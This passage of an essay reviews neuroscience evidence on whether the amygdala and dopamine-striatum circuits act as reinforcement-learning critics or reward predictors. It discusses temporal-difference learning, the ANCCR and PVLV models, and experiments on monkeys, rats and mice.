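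The central amygdala has many types of cells, as we might expect if it held separate predictors, but the genes a cell expresses don't show what it predicts. The Scientist's *how fear flows through the mind* describes a team that searched for genes that mark particular amygdala neurons and chose to study a group that makes the protein PKC-δ. Other groups matter for eating. The cells that make a mouse's stomach more acidic before a meal also help control the jaw, so one group can coordinate two reactions to food. *A Central Amygdala CRF Circuit Facilitates Learning about Weak Threats* (2017) identifies a group of cells by a stress-related chemical they produce. The group's role depends on how strong a threat is, and a weak threat can call for any of several reactions. Even a cell that triggers only one reaction may have learned from a more general signal.

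Inputs to these cells may also be specific to particular rewards. *Amygdala-cortical collaboration in reward learning and decision making* argues that the basolateral amygdala and part of the prefrontal cortex together store memories of particular rewards, which also depend on the animal's current state. A single number for how good a cue is could not distinguish a cue for water from a cue for food of equal value. Separate predictors for drinking and eating could, as could a predictor of which outcome is coming.

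### Neurons that track good and bad

In monkeys, some amygdala neurons appear to represent how good or bad a cue is. In *The primate amygdala represents the positive and negative value of visual stimuli*, Paton, Belova and colleagues (2006) recorded single neurons as monkeys learned which abstract pictures came before a drink and which came before an unpleasant puff of air. Some neurons fired more for pictures that predicted the drink, and others for pictures that predicted the puff of air. When the researchers changed what the pictures predicted, the neurons' responses changed quickly enough to account for the monkeys' learning.

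The same laboratory then studied responses to the drink and the air puff as well as the pictures, in an experiment whose abstract appears in *watching amygdala signal good and bad* (Bownds, 2008). The researchers tested whether the amygdala tracks the value of the animal's current situation, whatever event has just changed it. Many neurons behaved roughly that way. Neurons that responded more strongly to pictures with good outcomes also tended to respond more strongly to the drink than to the puff.

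This looks like a critic's output, but monkeys also lick for a drink and blink at a puff of air, so a neuron that fires for every sign of a drink could be predicting licking instead of value. A better test would check whether the same neuron's firing tracks value across several rewards that call for different reactions. *Functions of primate amygdala neurons in economic decisions and social decision simulation* (Grabenhorst and Schultz, 2021) argues that amygdala neurons carry reward values suitable for comparing options. These values wouldn't show whether the amygdala bootstraps, because a Monte Carlo learner would end up with the same values as a bootstrapping critic.

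A cue's learned value can also last longer than one would expect of a critic. According to the review *The amygdala*, rats need the basolateral amygdala to learn new actions that are reinforced only by a cue for reward. Animals keep working for such a cue long after it stops predicting the reward, and even after the reward has lost its appeal. Real outcomes should have corrected a critic's estimate by then, so the persistence looks somewhat more like that of a reward model that gets no new labels. However, a critic with a very low learning rate could also change slowly.

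Knowing what a cue predicts seems to have little effect on the amygdala's response to it. *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex* describes a brain-imaging experiment in which one group was told which cue came before shocks and when this changed, while another group had to learn this from the shocks. Responses in the striatum and part of the prefrontal cortex changed with the instructions, but those in the amygdala followed the shocks similarly in both groups. This fits a predictor that needs labels from experience, but it is hard to reconcile with Marblestone's example of a predictor that responds to the word "spider". Either such predictors are outside the amygdala, or they are too few for brain imaging to detect.

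### Monkeys without an amygdala

Testing whether an animal needs certain neurons requires damaging or inactivating them, because recordings only show what the neurons respond to. *Amygdala and Ventral Striatum Make Distinct Contributions to Reinforcement Learning* (Costa, Dal Monte and colleagues, 2016) compared four monkeys with damage to the amygdala, three with damage to the ventral striatum and four with neither. On each trial, a monkey chose one of two pictures by looking at it. One picture was more likely than the other to bring a little apple juice. Each pair lasted 80 trials, and the better picture became the worse one somewhere between trials 30 and 50.

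In the first, *stochastic* experiment, the better picture was rewarded on 80, 70 or 60 per cent of trials and the other on the remaining 20, 30 or 40 per cent. In the second, *deterministic* experiment, the better picture always brought juice and the other never did. The deterministic version hardly requires a value estimate, because a monkey that repeats every rewarded choice and switches after every failure will be right on nearly every trial. With odds of 80 to 20, the same strategy is right only 80 per cent of the time in the long run, and with odds of 60 to 40 only 60 per cent. To do better, the monkey has to combine the results of many trials, which a delta rule with a moderate learning rate does.

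Both kinds of damage made the monkeys choose the better picture less often, and damage to the amygdala had the larger effect. Costa and colleagues fitted a delta-rule model to the choices, with separate learning rates for rewarded and unrewarded trials. This model described the choices of all three groups better than a strategy of repeating rewarded choices and switching after failures. In the deterministic task, only the monkeys with amygdala damage had a lower learning rate than normal. In the stochastic task, both groups with damage learned less from rewards, and the amygdala group also learned less from failures.

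The monkeys with damage to the ventral striatum made extra errors in the deterministic task, but mostly because they hurried. When Costa and colleagues compared choices made at similar speeds, these monkeys did about as well as the healthy ones in that task, but still did worse in the stochastic task. The amygdala group chose no faster than healthy monkeys, so haste can't explain its errors.

The amygdala therefore helps monkeys learn which option to choose, in a task that doesn't involve freezing or any other particular innate reaction. We would expect this if the amygdala contributes a value or reward signal to the system that selects actions. But every trial ended after one choice and its outcome, so a critic would have had no later value estimate to learn from. Losing a critic could thus have had much the same effect as losing a reward model.

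The result also conflicts with some earlier experiments, in which monkeys with similar damage could still learn deterministic rewards and even did better than healthy monkeys at the first few reversals. Costa and colleagues think the animals' history may matter. All their monkeys did the stochastic task first, while the monkeys in the earlier studies had mostly learned that a picture either always or never brings a reward. The amygdala group might have had little trouble with only deterministic training, but Costa and colleagues doubt this because these monkeys learned much less from rewards in both tasks.

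### Attention and the learning rate

A lower learning rate has another possible explanation, which would make the amygdala neither a critic nor a reward model. John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed in 1980 that animals learn faster about a cue when its consequences have recently been surprising. The amount of attention a cue gets is its *associability*, and some researchers think that the amygdala calculates it. Costa and colleagues tested a version that adds associability to the delta rule:

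change in prediction = κ × associability × (label − prediction)

new associability = η × size of the error + (1 − η) × old associability

Here κ is a fixed learning rate, and η sets how quickly associability follows recent errors. Because associability depends only on the size of the error, an unexpected reward and a missing one can raise it equally. Suppose a cue has preceded juice so often that the prediction is 1 and associability has dropped to about 0. With κ and η both at 0.5, the first missing reward barely changes the prediction but raises associability to 0.5. The second missing reward then lowers the prediction by 0.25. Under the plain delta rule with a learning rate of 0.5, the first missing reward would have cut the prediction in half.

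Some evidence from people fits this account. In *The Human Centromedial Amygdala Contributes to Negative Prediction Error Signaling*, 38 people learned to expect pleasant or unpleasant tastes. The central and neighbouring medial parts of the amygdala became more active when a neutral result replaced a pleasant one. On the left side, they also became more active when a neutral result replaced an unpleasant one. A value error should have opposite signs in these two cases, because the result is worse than expected in the first and better than expected in the second. A surprise signal would rise in both, as activity on the left side did.

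Rhythms in the human amygdala during extinction are harder to reconcile with the attention explanation. *Adaptive shifts in amygdala–hippocampal theta coupling govern aversive learning and extinction* (2026) found more activity at about 35 cycles per second for a negative cue than for a neutral one while people learned, and the reverse during extinction. If this activity measured attention, the once-negative cue should have attracted more attention when the expected outcome failed to arrive, at least at first. The reversal doesn't fit a plain delta rule either, because a prediction that simply faded should have ended up level with the neutral cue.

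Costa and colleagues found only weak support for the attention account. Damage to the amygdala did not reduce η compared with healthy monkeys in either task, and in the stochastic task η was slightly higher. The delta rule without associability also fit every group's choices better than the version with it, after a correction for the extra parameter that associability adds. In several experiments on people, however, the version with associability better described bodily reactions to conditioned cues. Costa and colleagues suggest that the amygdala's effect on attention might appear in monkeys if the choices involved unexpected changes in a familiar sequence of cues, which their tasks did not include.

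## Evidence from the ventral striatum and its dopamine supply

The best evidence for a critic in the brain comes from the dopamine neurons of the *ventral tegmental area*, a small region of the midbrain, and from the nucleus accumbens, where many of their fibres end. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described how these neurons behave in monkeys learning to expect a bit of apple or juice after a flash of light. As The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* recounts, the neurons at first fired when the reward arrived but not when the light came on. After training, they fired at the light instead, and their firing dipped if no reward followed.

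A predictor trained with the delta rule on whole trials can explain the fading response to the reward and the dip. If the reward is 1, the error at the reward is 1 before learning and 0 afterwards, and −1 if an expected reward doesn't come. But only a critic has an error when the light comes on, as with the start of a frightening tone. The monkey can't know when the next light will come, so the value before it is low. If the light raises the value from 0 to 0.9 and γ is close to 1, the TD error is about +0.9 before any reward arrives.

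The review *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a more demanding test, in which monkeys worked through a sequence of steps that could bring several rewards. The chance of a reward rose towards the end of the sequence, but the discounted sum of all future rewards was highest in the middle. The neurons' responses closely matched the TD errors calculated from that sum. This counts against Byrnes's "switch", in which a predictor forecasts only the next override. If each reward causes an override, that forecast should have been highest near the end.

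### Suppressing dopamine at a cue

The dopamine burst at the light could be the prediction itself, a signal that the light is worth 0.9, rather than an error. A recording from a trained animal would look much the same either way. An experiment on 16 rats separated these possibilities by using optogenetics to suppress dopamine neurons for 2.5 seconds around the start of a cue.

The rats first learned that a visual cue, A, came before food. In the second-order part of the experiment, they then heard two new sounds, C and D, each followed by A but no food. The experimenters suppressed dopamine at the start of A when it followed C, but waited at least two minutes to suppress it when A followed D. In a later test without suppression, the rats went to the food port less when they heard C than when they heard D. So the burst at A was necessary for normal learning about C. But this result doesn't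 show whether the burst is an error or A's prediction. Suppressing an error would remove the teaching signal, and suppressing A's prediction would remove the rise in value that would have caused an error.

Blocking can test whether the burst at A acts as a prediction of food or as an error. The same rats also heard a new sound, X, together with A, and then got food. If the burst at A carried the prediction of food, suppressing it should have made the food unexpected again, and the rats should have learned about X. They learned no more about X than about a similar sound presented without the suppression. The burst therefore seems to act as an error at a moment when no reward arrives, as a bootstrapping critic requires. The rats could have learned C's value or a direct link from C to approaching the food port, and the result doesn't show which.

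### From the reward back to the cue

In the A-B-C example, the critic's estimates changed one state at a time, starting next to the reward. A Monte Carlo learner would have updated them all at the end of the first pass. If dopamine carries a critic's error, then as an animal learns, the dopamine burst should move gradually from the time of the reward to the time of the cue. Researchers looked for this shift for years without finding it.

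Amo, Matias and colleagues (2022), in *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses*, found that the dopamine response in mice moves gradually earlier during learning, both in the activity of dopamine cells and in dopamine release in the ventral striatum. In the experiment described in the first version of the work, *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning* (Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2020), seven untrained mice smelled an odour for one second and received water two seconds later. Early in training, dopamine rose mostly in the later part of the wait. The peak then moved towards the odour by about 4 milliseconds per trial, so it took around 250 trials to move by one second. All seven mice showed the shift. The timing of their licking did not move in the same way, so the shift was probably not a by-product of movement.

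The shift was faster in trained mice when an odour that had meant nothing began to predict water. A completely new odour often triggered an immediate burst as well, probably because the mice generalised from earlier odours, and only a later second peak moved. Experiments on trained animals may have missed the shift partly for this reason and partly because the moving bump can be very small. In simulations, a slow sensor like the one used in the mice made a critic's small bumps easier to see by adding them up over time, but did not create a shift when the learner used Monte Carlo updates. The shift is therefore evidence for bootstrapping, not just for a forecast of future reward.

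It is also disputed. An earlier experiment, *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling in ventral and posterior striatum in mice*, found that the response to an expected reward shrank within a single session, while the response to the odour took weeks to grow. In a simple critic, both changes should depend on the same growing value. The reward response fitted the Rescorla-Wagner rule well, but the odour response developed much more slowly than the mice learned to lick.

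### Dopamine as a signal of causes

In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) proposed that dopamine does not carry a TD error. An animal could wait until something important happens and then search its memory for the cause, instead of predicting forwards from every cue. Suppose a bell rings 20 times, food follows 10 of the rings, and food never comes without a bell. The chance that food follows a ring is 0.5, but looking back from the food, the chance that a bell came first is 1.

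Their model starts with the backward relationship, comparing how often a cue has occurred shortly before rewards with how often it occurs in general. It then uses Bayes' rule to work out the forward prediction, which for the bell is 1 × 10/20 = 0.5. It combines the two and subtracts whatever other cues already explain, which gives the *adjusted net contingency for causal relations*, or ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"). According to Jeong and colleagues, dopamine signals this quantity, and the signal marks an event as important enough for the animal to look for its cause. Food is innately important, and a bell becomes important once the animal has learned that it causes food.

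In simulations, ANCCR also reproduces the three findings of 1997. Jeong and colleagues therefore designed eleven tests in which they expected its predictions to differ from those of TD learning, and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice. They concluded that the results matched ANCCR's predictions in all eleven tests.

In the simplest test, eight mice received drops of sugar solution at random times, on average every 12 seconds. A critic's error should be largest for the first drops and then shrink slightly as the mice learn to expect sugar in those surroundings. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not have to learn that sugar was good.

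In another test, the delay between a sound and the sugar increased from 3 to 9 seconds. If γ is 0.9 per second, the value of the sound should fall from 0.73 to 0.39. The mice quickly learned to lick later, but their dopamine response to the sound did not change significantly. In extinction, the response also stayed positive long after the mice had stopped licking. According to ANCCR, this is because a memory of what came before past rewards doesn't change when no new rewards come.

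Jeong and colleagues found no bump moving backwards. In both their experiment and that of Amo and colleagues, the reward came about three seconds after the cue began, so the length of the delay can't explain the disagreement. When mice received one cue, then a second, then sugar, the dopamine responses to both cues rose together at first. Mice still learned about the first cue when light suppressed their dopamine neurons from the second cue until the sugar, whereas the simulated critic learned nothing.

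This last result may be compatible with the experiment on second-order conditioning in rats, even though the two seem to conflict. The rats got no food while they learned about C, so the burst at A was probably the main teaching signal available. The mice still got sugar, so they could have linked the first cue to it directly. ANCCR allows this, and so might a critic that uses each error to update states from several seconds earlier.

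It is also unclear whether the dopamine response to a cue develops before or after licking during learning. Jeong and colleagues found that the response appeared long before mice began to lick in anticipation. In one mouse, the response appeared on day 4 and the licking on day 12. In *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling in ventral and posterior striatum in mice*, the cue response lagged behind licking. Both results suggest that behaviour does not simply follow the dopamine response to a cue.

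*Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, an essay in The Transmitter by a researcher who favours TD learning, objects that Jeong and colleagues tested only fairly simple critics. It also describes an experiment that its author considers hard for ANCCR to explain. Mice in virtual reality moved towards a reward, and the experimenters teleported them closer to it or farther away. Dopamine rose briefly after a jump forwards and fell briefly after a jump backwards, as a TD error would. Jeong and colleagues had reported that ANCCR could reproduce this result, but the essay's author found that the output of their code did not match the recordings.

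### Extra rewards between trials

One of the eleven tests added sugar at random between trials, while sugar still followed every cue. The dopamine response to the cue fell faster than in extinction. This is easy to explain if dopamine depends on what share of rewards the cue precedes. A critic that represents only the time between cue and reward predicts no change.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, added a control that Jeong and colleagues did not have. Their mice learned that odour A brought water 75 per cent of the time and that odour B brought none. Odour A occurred on 40 per cent of trials and odour B on 20 per cent, and nothing happened on the remaining 40 per cent. The researchers then gave one group of mice water without warning on 75 per cent of those empty trials. Another group got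 the same extra water, but after a third odour, C.

Mice that got the extra water without warning licked less after odour A, and their dopamine response to the odour fell over five sessions. In the group with odour C, licking after odour A did not decrease, and the dopamine response fell less. The number of rewards can't explain the difference, because both groups got the same number. Odour A also raised the chance of water equally in both groups, from 50 per cent on other trials to 75 per cent.

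A critic can explain it because its error at odour A depends on the value just before the odour. A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose the delay between an odour and water halves the water's value, the wait for the next trial halves it again, and we ignore everything after that trial. Odour A is then worth 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 in every condition, but the value of waiting for the next trial varies:

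| What happens on the other 40% of trials | Value before odour A | Value at odour A | TD error at odour A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 | 0.375 | 0.300 |
| Water after odour C | 0.150 | 0.375 | 0.225 |
| Water without warning | 0.225 | 0.375 | 0.150 |

Water that comes without warning raises the value of waiting most because it could arrive immediately, whereas the mouse still has to wait for water after odour C.

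This explanation requires the critic to represent the time between trials. In the model that fitted best, Qian and colleagues divided this time into a state just after a trial, when nothing will happen for a while, and a state in which the next trial could begin at any moment. As time passes, the model assigns a higher probability to the second state, so the value rises. Licking followed this pattern. After odour B, mice that were getting water without warning stopped licking and then gradually started again.

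Qian and colleagues also tried 21,000 combinations of settings for ANCCR, and none gave the right result. This is because the model looks back from each reward, and odour A came before half the rewards in both groups, so the model's starting point is nearly the same for both.

ANCCR's defenders can object that someone who is free to choose the states can make a critic fit almost any result. Jeong and colleagues had already admitted that they couldn't rule out every possible set of states, which they regarded as a weakness of the critic theory. Qian and colleagues partly answered this objection by using TD errors to train small neural networks that carry information from one moment to the next. The networks received only the odours and rewards, but they reproduced the main results and developed a similar representation of the wait without anyone designing it. However, the brain is unlikely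 to train itself the way the researchers trained these networks.

The experiment supports a prospective value signal. But like other results that depend only on the values an animal ends up with, it doesn't show whether the brain bootstraps.

### A temporal difference built into a circuit

If dopamine neurons signal changes in value, something has to subtract an earlier value from a later one. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) traced this subtraction to the connection between the striatum and the dopamine neurons. The striatum has two main types of neurons, called D1 and D2 after the dopamine receptors they carry.

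In the first part of the study, mice smelled an odour and then, in place of a natural reward, received a light pulse that excited dopamine fibres in the lateral nucleus accumbens. The researchers adjusted the light to release about as much dopamine as a drop of water does. Over days of training, dopamine began to rise at the odour and dip when the expected light did not come, and it rose less when the light did come. The rise at the odour and the dip were only about 5 per cent of the response to unexpected water. D1 neurons also responded increasingly to the odour, while D2 neurons did not. D1 neurons did not respond to the dopamine pulse, so their activity resembled a prediction of reward rather than a signal that reward had arrived.

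The second part worked in the opposite direction. In untrained mice, the researchers used light to make D1 neurons fire in seven patterns, including steady trains of pulses and rising or falling ramps. The D1 neurons followed each pattern, but dopamine did not. It rose briefly when a steady train began, settled below its resting level while the train continued, and dropped further when it ended. This is roughly what a TD error would do if the firing of the D1 neurons were the value. In continuous time, the error without a reward is

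rate of change of value + ln γ × value

When the value is steady, the first term is 0. The second term is 0 if γ is 1 and negative if γ is less than 1. Campbell and colleagues estimated γ at about 0.53 per second, which makes ln γ about −0.63. When they fixed γ at 1, their model predicted new data considerably worse.

This is some evidence against Byrnes's account, which implies that dopamine should either follow a steady output or stay near its resting level. It did neither in this experiment. A prediction stored in these D1 neurons would tend to fade during a long wait, as an ordinary critic's would. But the light forced many neurons to fire together, and only for a few seconds. The estimates of γ for two other parts of the striatum were also somewhat closer to 1, although the difference was not statistically significant.

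A γ of 0.53 per second is also very low for an animal that plans. A reward 10 seconds away would count for 0.2 per cent of its size. Another laboratory estimated γ at about 0.9, which would raise that figure to 35 per cent. Dopamine neurons may each have their own discount factor. Neuroscience News' *Brain's Reward Center Tracks Not Just What, But When Rewards Arrive* reports that these neurons represent when future rewards will come, not just a single weighted sum of them. The brain could therefore have many critics with different time horizons.

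Campbell and colleagues also checked whether the accumbens matters for natural rewards. They trained mice to expect water after an odour, then silenced the lateral nucleus accumbens with a drug. The dopamine response to the odour fell. The response to the expected water rose sharply, but the response to unexpected water did not change. It was as if the dopamine neurons had lost part of the prediction they normally subtract from the reward.

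Together, the two artificial experiments show both halves of a bootstrapping loop, in which dopamine strengthens the D1 response to an earlier odour and a rise in D1 firing triggers dopamine. They did not show the two halves working together to pass value from one cue to an earlier one. The rats' second-order conditioning makes this plausible, since blocking the burst at A interfered with learning about C.

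Vijay Namboodiri, who leads the group behind ANCCR, said in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) that the study was valuable but did not "totally rule out" his model. He pointed out that ANCCR also involves a difference in value between the current state and the previous one. He is right that finding a subtraction doesn't show how the brain learned the values being subtracted. D1 neurons could carry a value learned by looking back from rewards. But ANCCR would have to explain why dopamine falls below its resting level while D1 firing is steady, a drop that follows directly from TD learning with γ below 1.

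Kauê Costa, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, told Mesa that changing the mice's choices by stimulating the circuit would be stronger evidence than the changes in facial movement the team measured. Nathaniel Daw, who studies computational models of the brain, said it was still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value in the first place. Innate circuits should matter most at this step, which the light pulses bypassed.

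### Dopamine's direct effect on behaviour

Most of these experiments use licking to measure what a mouse has learned. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, concluded from data analysis and modelling that dopamine also drives such reactions directly. A mouse might therefore lick more after a large dopamine burst even if its estimate of future reward has not changed.

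This would explain why the mice in the experiment with extra water licked less after odour A, even though the odour brought water just as often as before and its value in the model hardly changed. The TD error at the odour fell, and if this error directly encourages licking, the licking should fall too. This explanation applies less well to the second-order experiment in rats, because the rats that responded less to C did so in a test without any suppression.

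Dopamine may still affect behavior more through learning than by directly prompting movement. Lee, Claar and colleagues, in *Temporally restricted dopaminergic control of reward-conditioned movements*, suppressed dopamine neurons either before or after a reward. Suppression after the reward had a greater effect on the animals' anticipatory licking, which fits a teaching signal better than a command to move.

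Joshua Dudman and Luke Coddington have proposed that dopamine controls how fast an animal learns, instead of carrying the prediction error. Mah, Golden and Constantinople tested this in *Dopamine transients encode reward prediction errors independent of learning rates* (2024), using rats that learned faster when they were less certain about the rewards available. Dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens reflected prediction errors but did not vary with the learning rate, which makes the proposal less likely to be true of that part of the striatum.

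### What the striatum stores

A TD error could train something other than a single estimate of value. According to Pan Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), the hypothesis that dopamine from the ventral tegmental area creates the values of states in the nucleus accumbens is prominent but not fully tested. The D1 recordings support this hypothesis, but other results show that the striatum holds more than an average, and that dopamine may not be needed for the average.

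A cue that always brings 4 drops of water and a cue that brings 2 or 6 drops equally often have the same average reward, so a textbook critic would give them the same value. According to *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, neurons in the mouse striatum also represent how much the reward varies. D1 neurons mostly encode the upper end of the range and D2 neurons the lower end. Destroying the dopamine inputs disorganised this representation, but the coding of average reward remained. Another signal may therefore be able to teach the striatum average values, or the striatum may receive them from elsewhere in the brain.

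Dopamine can also drive learning about things that have no value. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, rats learned about neutral cues without food. Artificial bursts of dopamine let them learn a link that blocking would otherwise have prevented, but did not make the cue valuable in itself. If dopamine carried only a value error, an extra burst should have raised the cue's value. A review, *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information beyond value* (2025), also argues that these errors help animals learn more than value. The learning rule could still resemble TD learning, since a general value function can predict any signal, but the predictor would no longer be a critic in the usual sense.

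Differences between dopamine neurons suggest the same conclusion, although one influential explanation preserves a single value. As mice navigated a virtual maze, some neurons responded to visual cues and others to movement or to cognitive parts of the task. Lee, Daw, Witten and colleagues proposed in 2024 that each neuron still signals a reward prediction error, but calculates it from only some features of the world, as The Transmitter explains. Suppose that a light and a sound come on together, and the light raises the total value by 0.6 and the sound by 0.3. One neuron might signal the 0.6 and another the 0.3, and the population would signal the full error of 0.9. All the neurons could still respond to an unexpected reward. Dudman objects that the model fits the recordings only qualitatively.

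In this model, the neurons divide up the inputs to a single forecast of reward, so it doesn't support Byrnes's account, which has separate predictors with separate outputs for salivation, flinching and other reactions. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, at the back, may support that account better. The neurons that supply it respond to threats but not to rewards, and seem to help mice learn to avoid danger. They could be training a predictor of danger that is separate from the forecast of reward. Campbell and colleagues did not stimulate D1 neurons there, so it is not known whether a steady expectation of danger would also push dopamine below its resting level.

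## The PVLV model, which predicts reward without temporal-difference learning

Two delta-rule predictors can together produce the dopamine burst at the start of a cue. This burst is the main reason to think that dopamine carries a critic's error. *PVLV* (O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues, 2007) describes a model with a *primary value* (PV) system, which learns when to expect a reward such as food, and a *learned value* (LV) system, which learns what cues are worth. Neither system learns from its own later output. *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine* (Mollick, Hazy and colleagues, 2020) extends the model and changes some of its learning rules.

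O'Reilly and colleagues thought that a critic's method of passing value back from the reward one step at a time was too fragile for ordinary life, where the delay between a cue and its reward varies. For example, a dog learns that a jingling leash means a walk, even though its owner sometimes takes longer to leave the house.

### The two systems

Each system has a part that excites dopamine neurons and a part that inhibits them. In the PV system, the lateral hypothalamus responds innately to food and excites them. A group of neurons in the ventral striatum inhibits them, and learns at every moment by the delta rule:

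change in expected reward = learning rate × (reward received − expected reward)

These striatal neurons also receive a timing signal that starts with the cue, so they learn to fire when the food is due. Once the expected reward equals the actual one, excitation and inhibition cancel, and the food no longer causes a burst. If the food doesn't come, only the inhibition remains and dopamine dips.

The PV system alone is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, so it can't produce a burst at the cue. The LV system does this through the central amygdala, which learns by the delta rule with a condition attached:

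change in cue's value = learning rate × (reward received − cue's value), if the reward received or the expected reward is above a threshold

change in cue's value = 0, otherwise

Without the condition, the plain delta rule would reduce a cue's value every time the cue came on, because there is no food at that moment and the label would be 0. With the condition, the amygdala learns only when food arrives or is due. It has to learn when food is due but doesn't arrive, because otherwise a cue that no longer brought food would keep its value forever.

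The LV system also has an inhibitory part in the ventral striatum. It learns by the same rule under the same condition, but 50 times more slowly in the simulations, so it acts as a slow copy of the cue's value. The dopamine signal is then:

dopamine = reward received − expected reward, if the condition holds

dopamine = cue's value − slow copy of cue's value, otherwise

The model makes the LV system's connections temporarily weaken soon after a cue starts, so that the cue causes a burst only at its start.

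The amygdala part is like a reward model in that all its labels come from the hypothalamus's response to food. But its output anticipates food that is still some way off, and the resulting dopamine trains the system that chooses actions, as a critic does.

### One cue paired with food

Suppose that a light comes on and stays on for two seconds, until food worth 1 arrives. Let the learning rate be 0.2 for the light's value, 0.004 for the slow copy and 0.1 for the expected reward. The table gives the numbers at the start of each pairing:

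| Pairing | Light's value | Slow copy | Burst at light | Expected reward | Burst at food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 31 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 301 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0 |

By the sixth pairing, both the light and the food cause large bursts. Mollick and colleagues point out that dopamine neurons in monkeys also respond to both for much of training. A critic can go through such a stage too, but the sizes of its two bursts depend on each other. If the light led directly to the food, without discounting, a simple critic's bursts would always add up to 1, whereas PVLV's add up to 1.24 at this stage.

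The burst at the light eventually fades as the slow copy catches up. O'Reilly and colleagues included the slow copy because a familiar cue would otherwise strengthen the same actions indefinitely. A critic's error would not fade this way if the light came at unpredictable times. The slow copy learns too slowly to affect their conditioning simulations, so they did not test this.

If the food stops after 30 pairings, the first omission produces a dip of −0.96 and lowers the light's value from 1.00 to 0.80. The value keeps falling only while the expected reward stays above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.2, the expected reward takes 15 omissions to fall below it, and by then the light's value is 0.04. If we swap the learning rates of the amygdala and the striatum, the expected reward falls below the threshold after only eight omissions, and the light's value stays at 0.41. The amygdala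 therefore has to learn faster than the striatum.

*Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling in ventral and posterior striatum in mice* found the opposite order, with the response to the reward changing much sooner than the response to the odour. This supports PVLV's use of two separate systems, since separate systems can easily learn at different speeds, but the model needs the system that responds to the odour to learn faster.

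The light also has to stay on until the food arrives, because the amygdala can't strengthen an input that is no longer active. In the A-B-C example, the amygdala would learn a value for C but none for A or B, like the predictor of immediate reward. If working memory kept A active until the reward, A would start to gain value on the first pass, two passes earlier than in the critic. This fits the finding that animals need the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex to learn about a cue that ends before the outcome, but not about one that lasts until then.

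### When the timing varies

O'Reilly and colleagues compared PVLV with a critic that looked one step ahead. In one test, a cue stayed on while a random number of distracting stimuli, up to 3, 6 or 12, came and went. A reward followed with a probability between 0.1 and 1. The critic produced a reliable burst at the cue when delays were short and rewards were likely, but not when delays were longer and rewards rarer. PVLV still produced one with up to 12 distractors and a reward probability of 0.1. In a second test, one stimulus determined which of several later stimuli would bring a reward, and PVLV again gave more reliable bursts.

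Animals also seem to cope with variable timing. O'Reilly and colleagues cite three experiments in which conditioning worked as well with variable delays as with fixed ones. But they tested a simple critic without *eligibility traces*, which are fading records of recent inputs that let one error update states from several steps earlier. They acknowledged that some version of TD learning could probably handle the task. *Timing and expectation of reward* (Vitay and Hamker, 2014) describes critics that use such traces, or a learned memory of the time since the cue, and fit dopamine recordings better than the early versions did.

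PVLV's robustness may also come with a tendency to overvalue cues when reward is unlikely and its timing varies. Suppose that food follows a cue on one trial in five, at any of 12 equally likely moments. The expected reward at each moment is about 0.2 / 12, or 0.017. With a threshold of 0.2, the amygdala learns nothing from the trials without food, so the cue's value climbs towards 1, the same as if food always came. A critic without discounting would settle at about 0.2. PVLV doesn't have this problem when the timing is fixed and food comes half the time, because the expected reward of 0.5 is above the threshold and the value settles at 0.5. One could test this by recording dopamine responses to cues that predict food with different probabilities after variable delays.

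The model also depends on a timing signal. Vitay and Hamker object that neither the 2007 version nor a later one, described in *Neural mechanisms of acquired phasic dopamine responses in learning* (2010), explains how this signal adjusts to different delays. Both versions attribute the signal to the cerebellum, whose role in learning about rewards was still unknown.

Mollick and colleagues moved the timing signal to the prefrontal cortex. They propose that a cue switches on an expectation of a particular reward there, and that the reward switches it off. This explains why, when food comes early, dopamine rises at the food but does not dip at the usual time. But they set the timing signal by hand in their simulations, so they have not shown that a network could learn it.

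### The 2020 revision

Mollick's co-authors included O'Reilly and Seth Herd, who compares the amygdala to a critic. Their version of PVLV has separate pathways for four kinds of reward and four kinds of punishment, which could represent outcomes such as water, food and shock. The pathways merge into a single number only near the end, at the dopamine neurons and at the lateral habenula, a small region that makes dopamine neurons pause. This brings PVLV closer to Byrnes's picture of many learned predictors, but each pathway predicts an outcome, such as water, rather than an innate reaction, such as salivation.

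Each pathway also has neurons that learn when the outcome will not come. In the earlier version, extinction just reduced a cue's value. But animals usually relearn an extinguished reaction faster than they first learned it, and the reaction often returns in a different place, so extinction can't have erased everything. In the revised model, the original learning largely survives, and a second group of neurons learns to oppose it in a particular setting. These neurons can learn only while the neurons that predict the outcome are active. Otherwise they would have to learn about every reward that fails to arrive at any moment.

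The amygdala's new learning rule works in steps of 100 milliseconds:

change in connection = learning rate × earlier input × (1 + size of dopamine signal) × (activity now − activity one step earlier)

Food activates these neurons directly, so it still acts as a label. But a familiar cue activates them too, which makes the rule look much more like TD learning. Suppose a new cue comes one step before a familiar cue, and the familiar cue raises a neuron's activity from 0 to 0.8 and causes a dopamine signal of 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new cue's connection grows by 0.1 × 1 × 1.8 × 0.8 = 0.144. A critic with the same learning rate and no discounting would raise the new cue's value by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. In both cases, the learned response to the familiar cue strengthens the new cue without any food.

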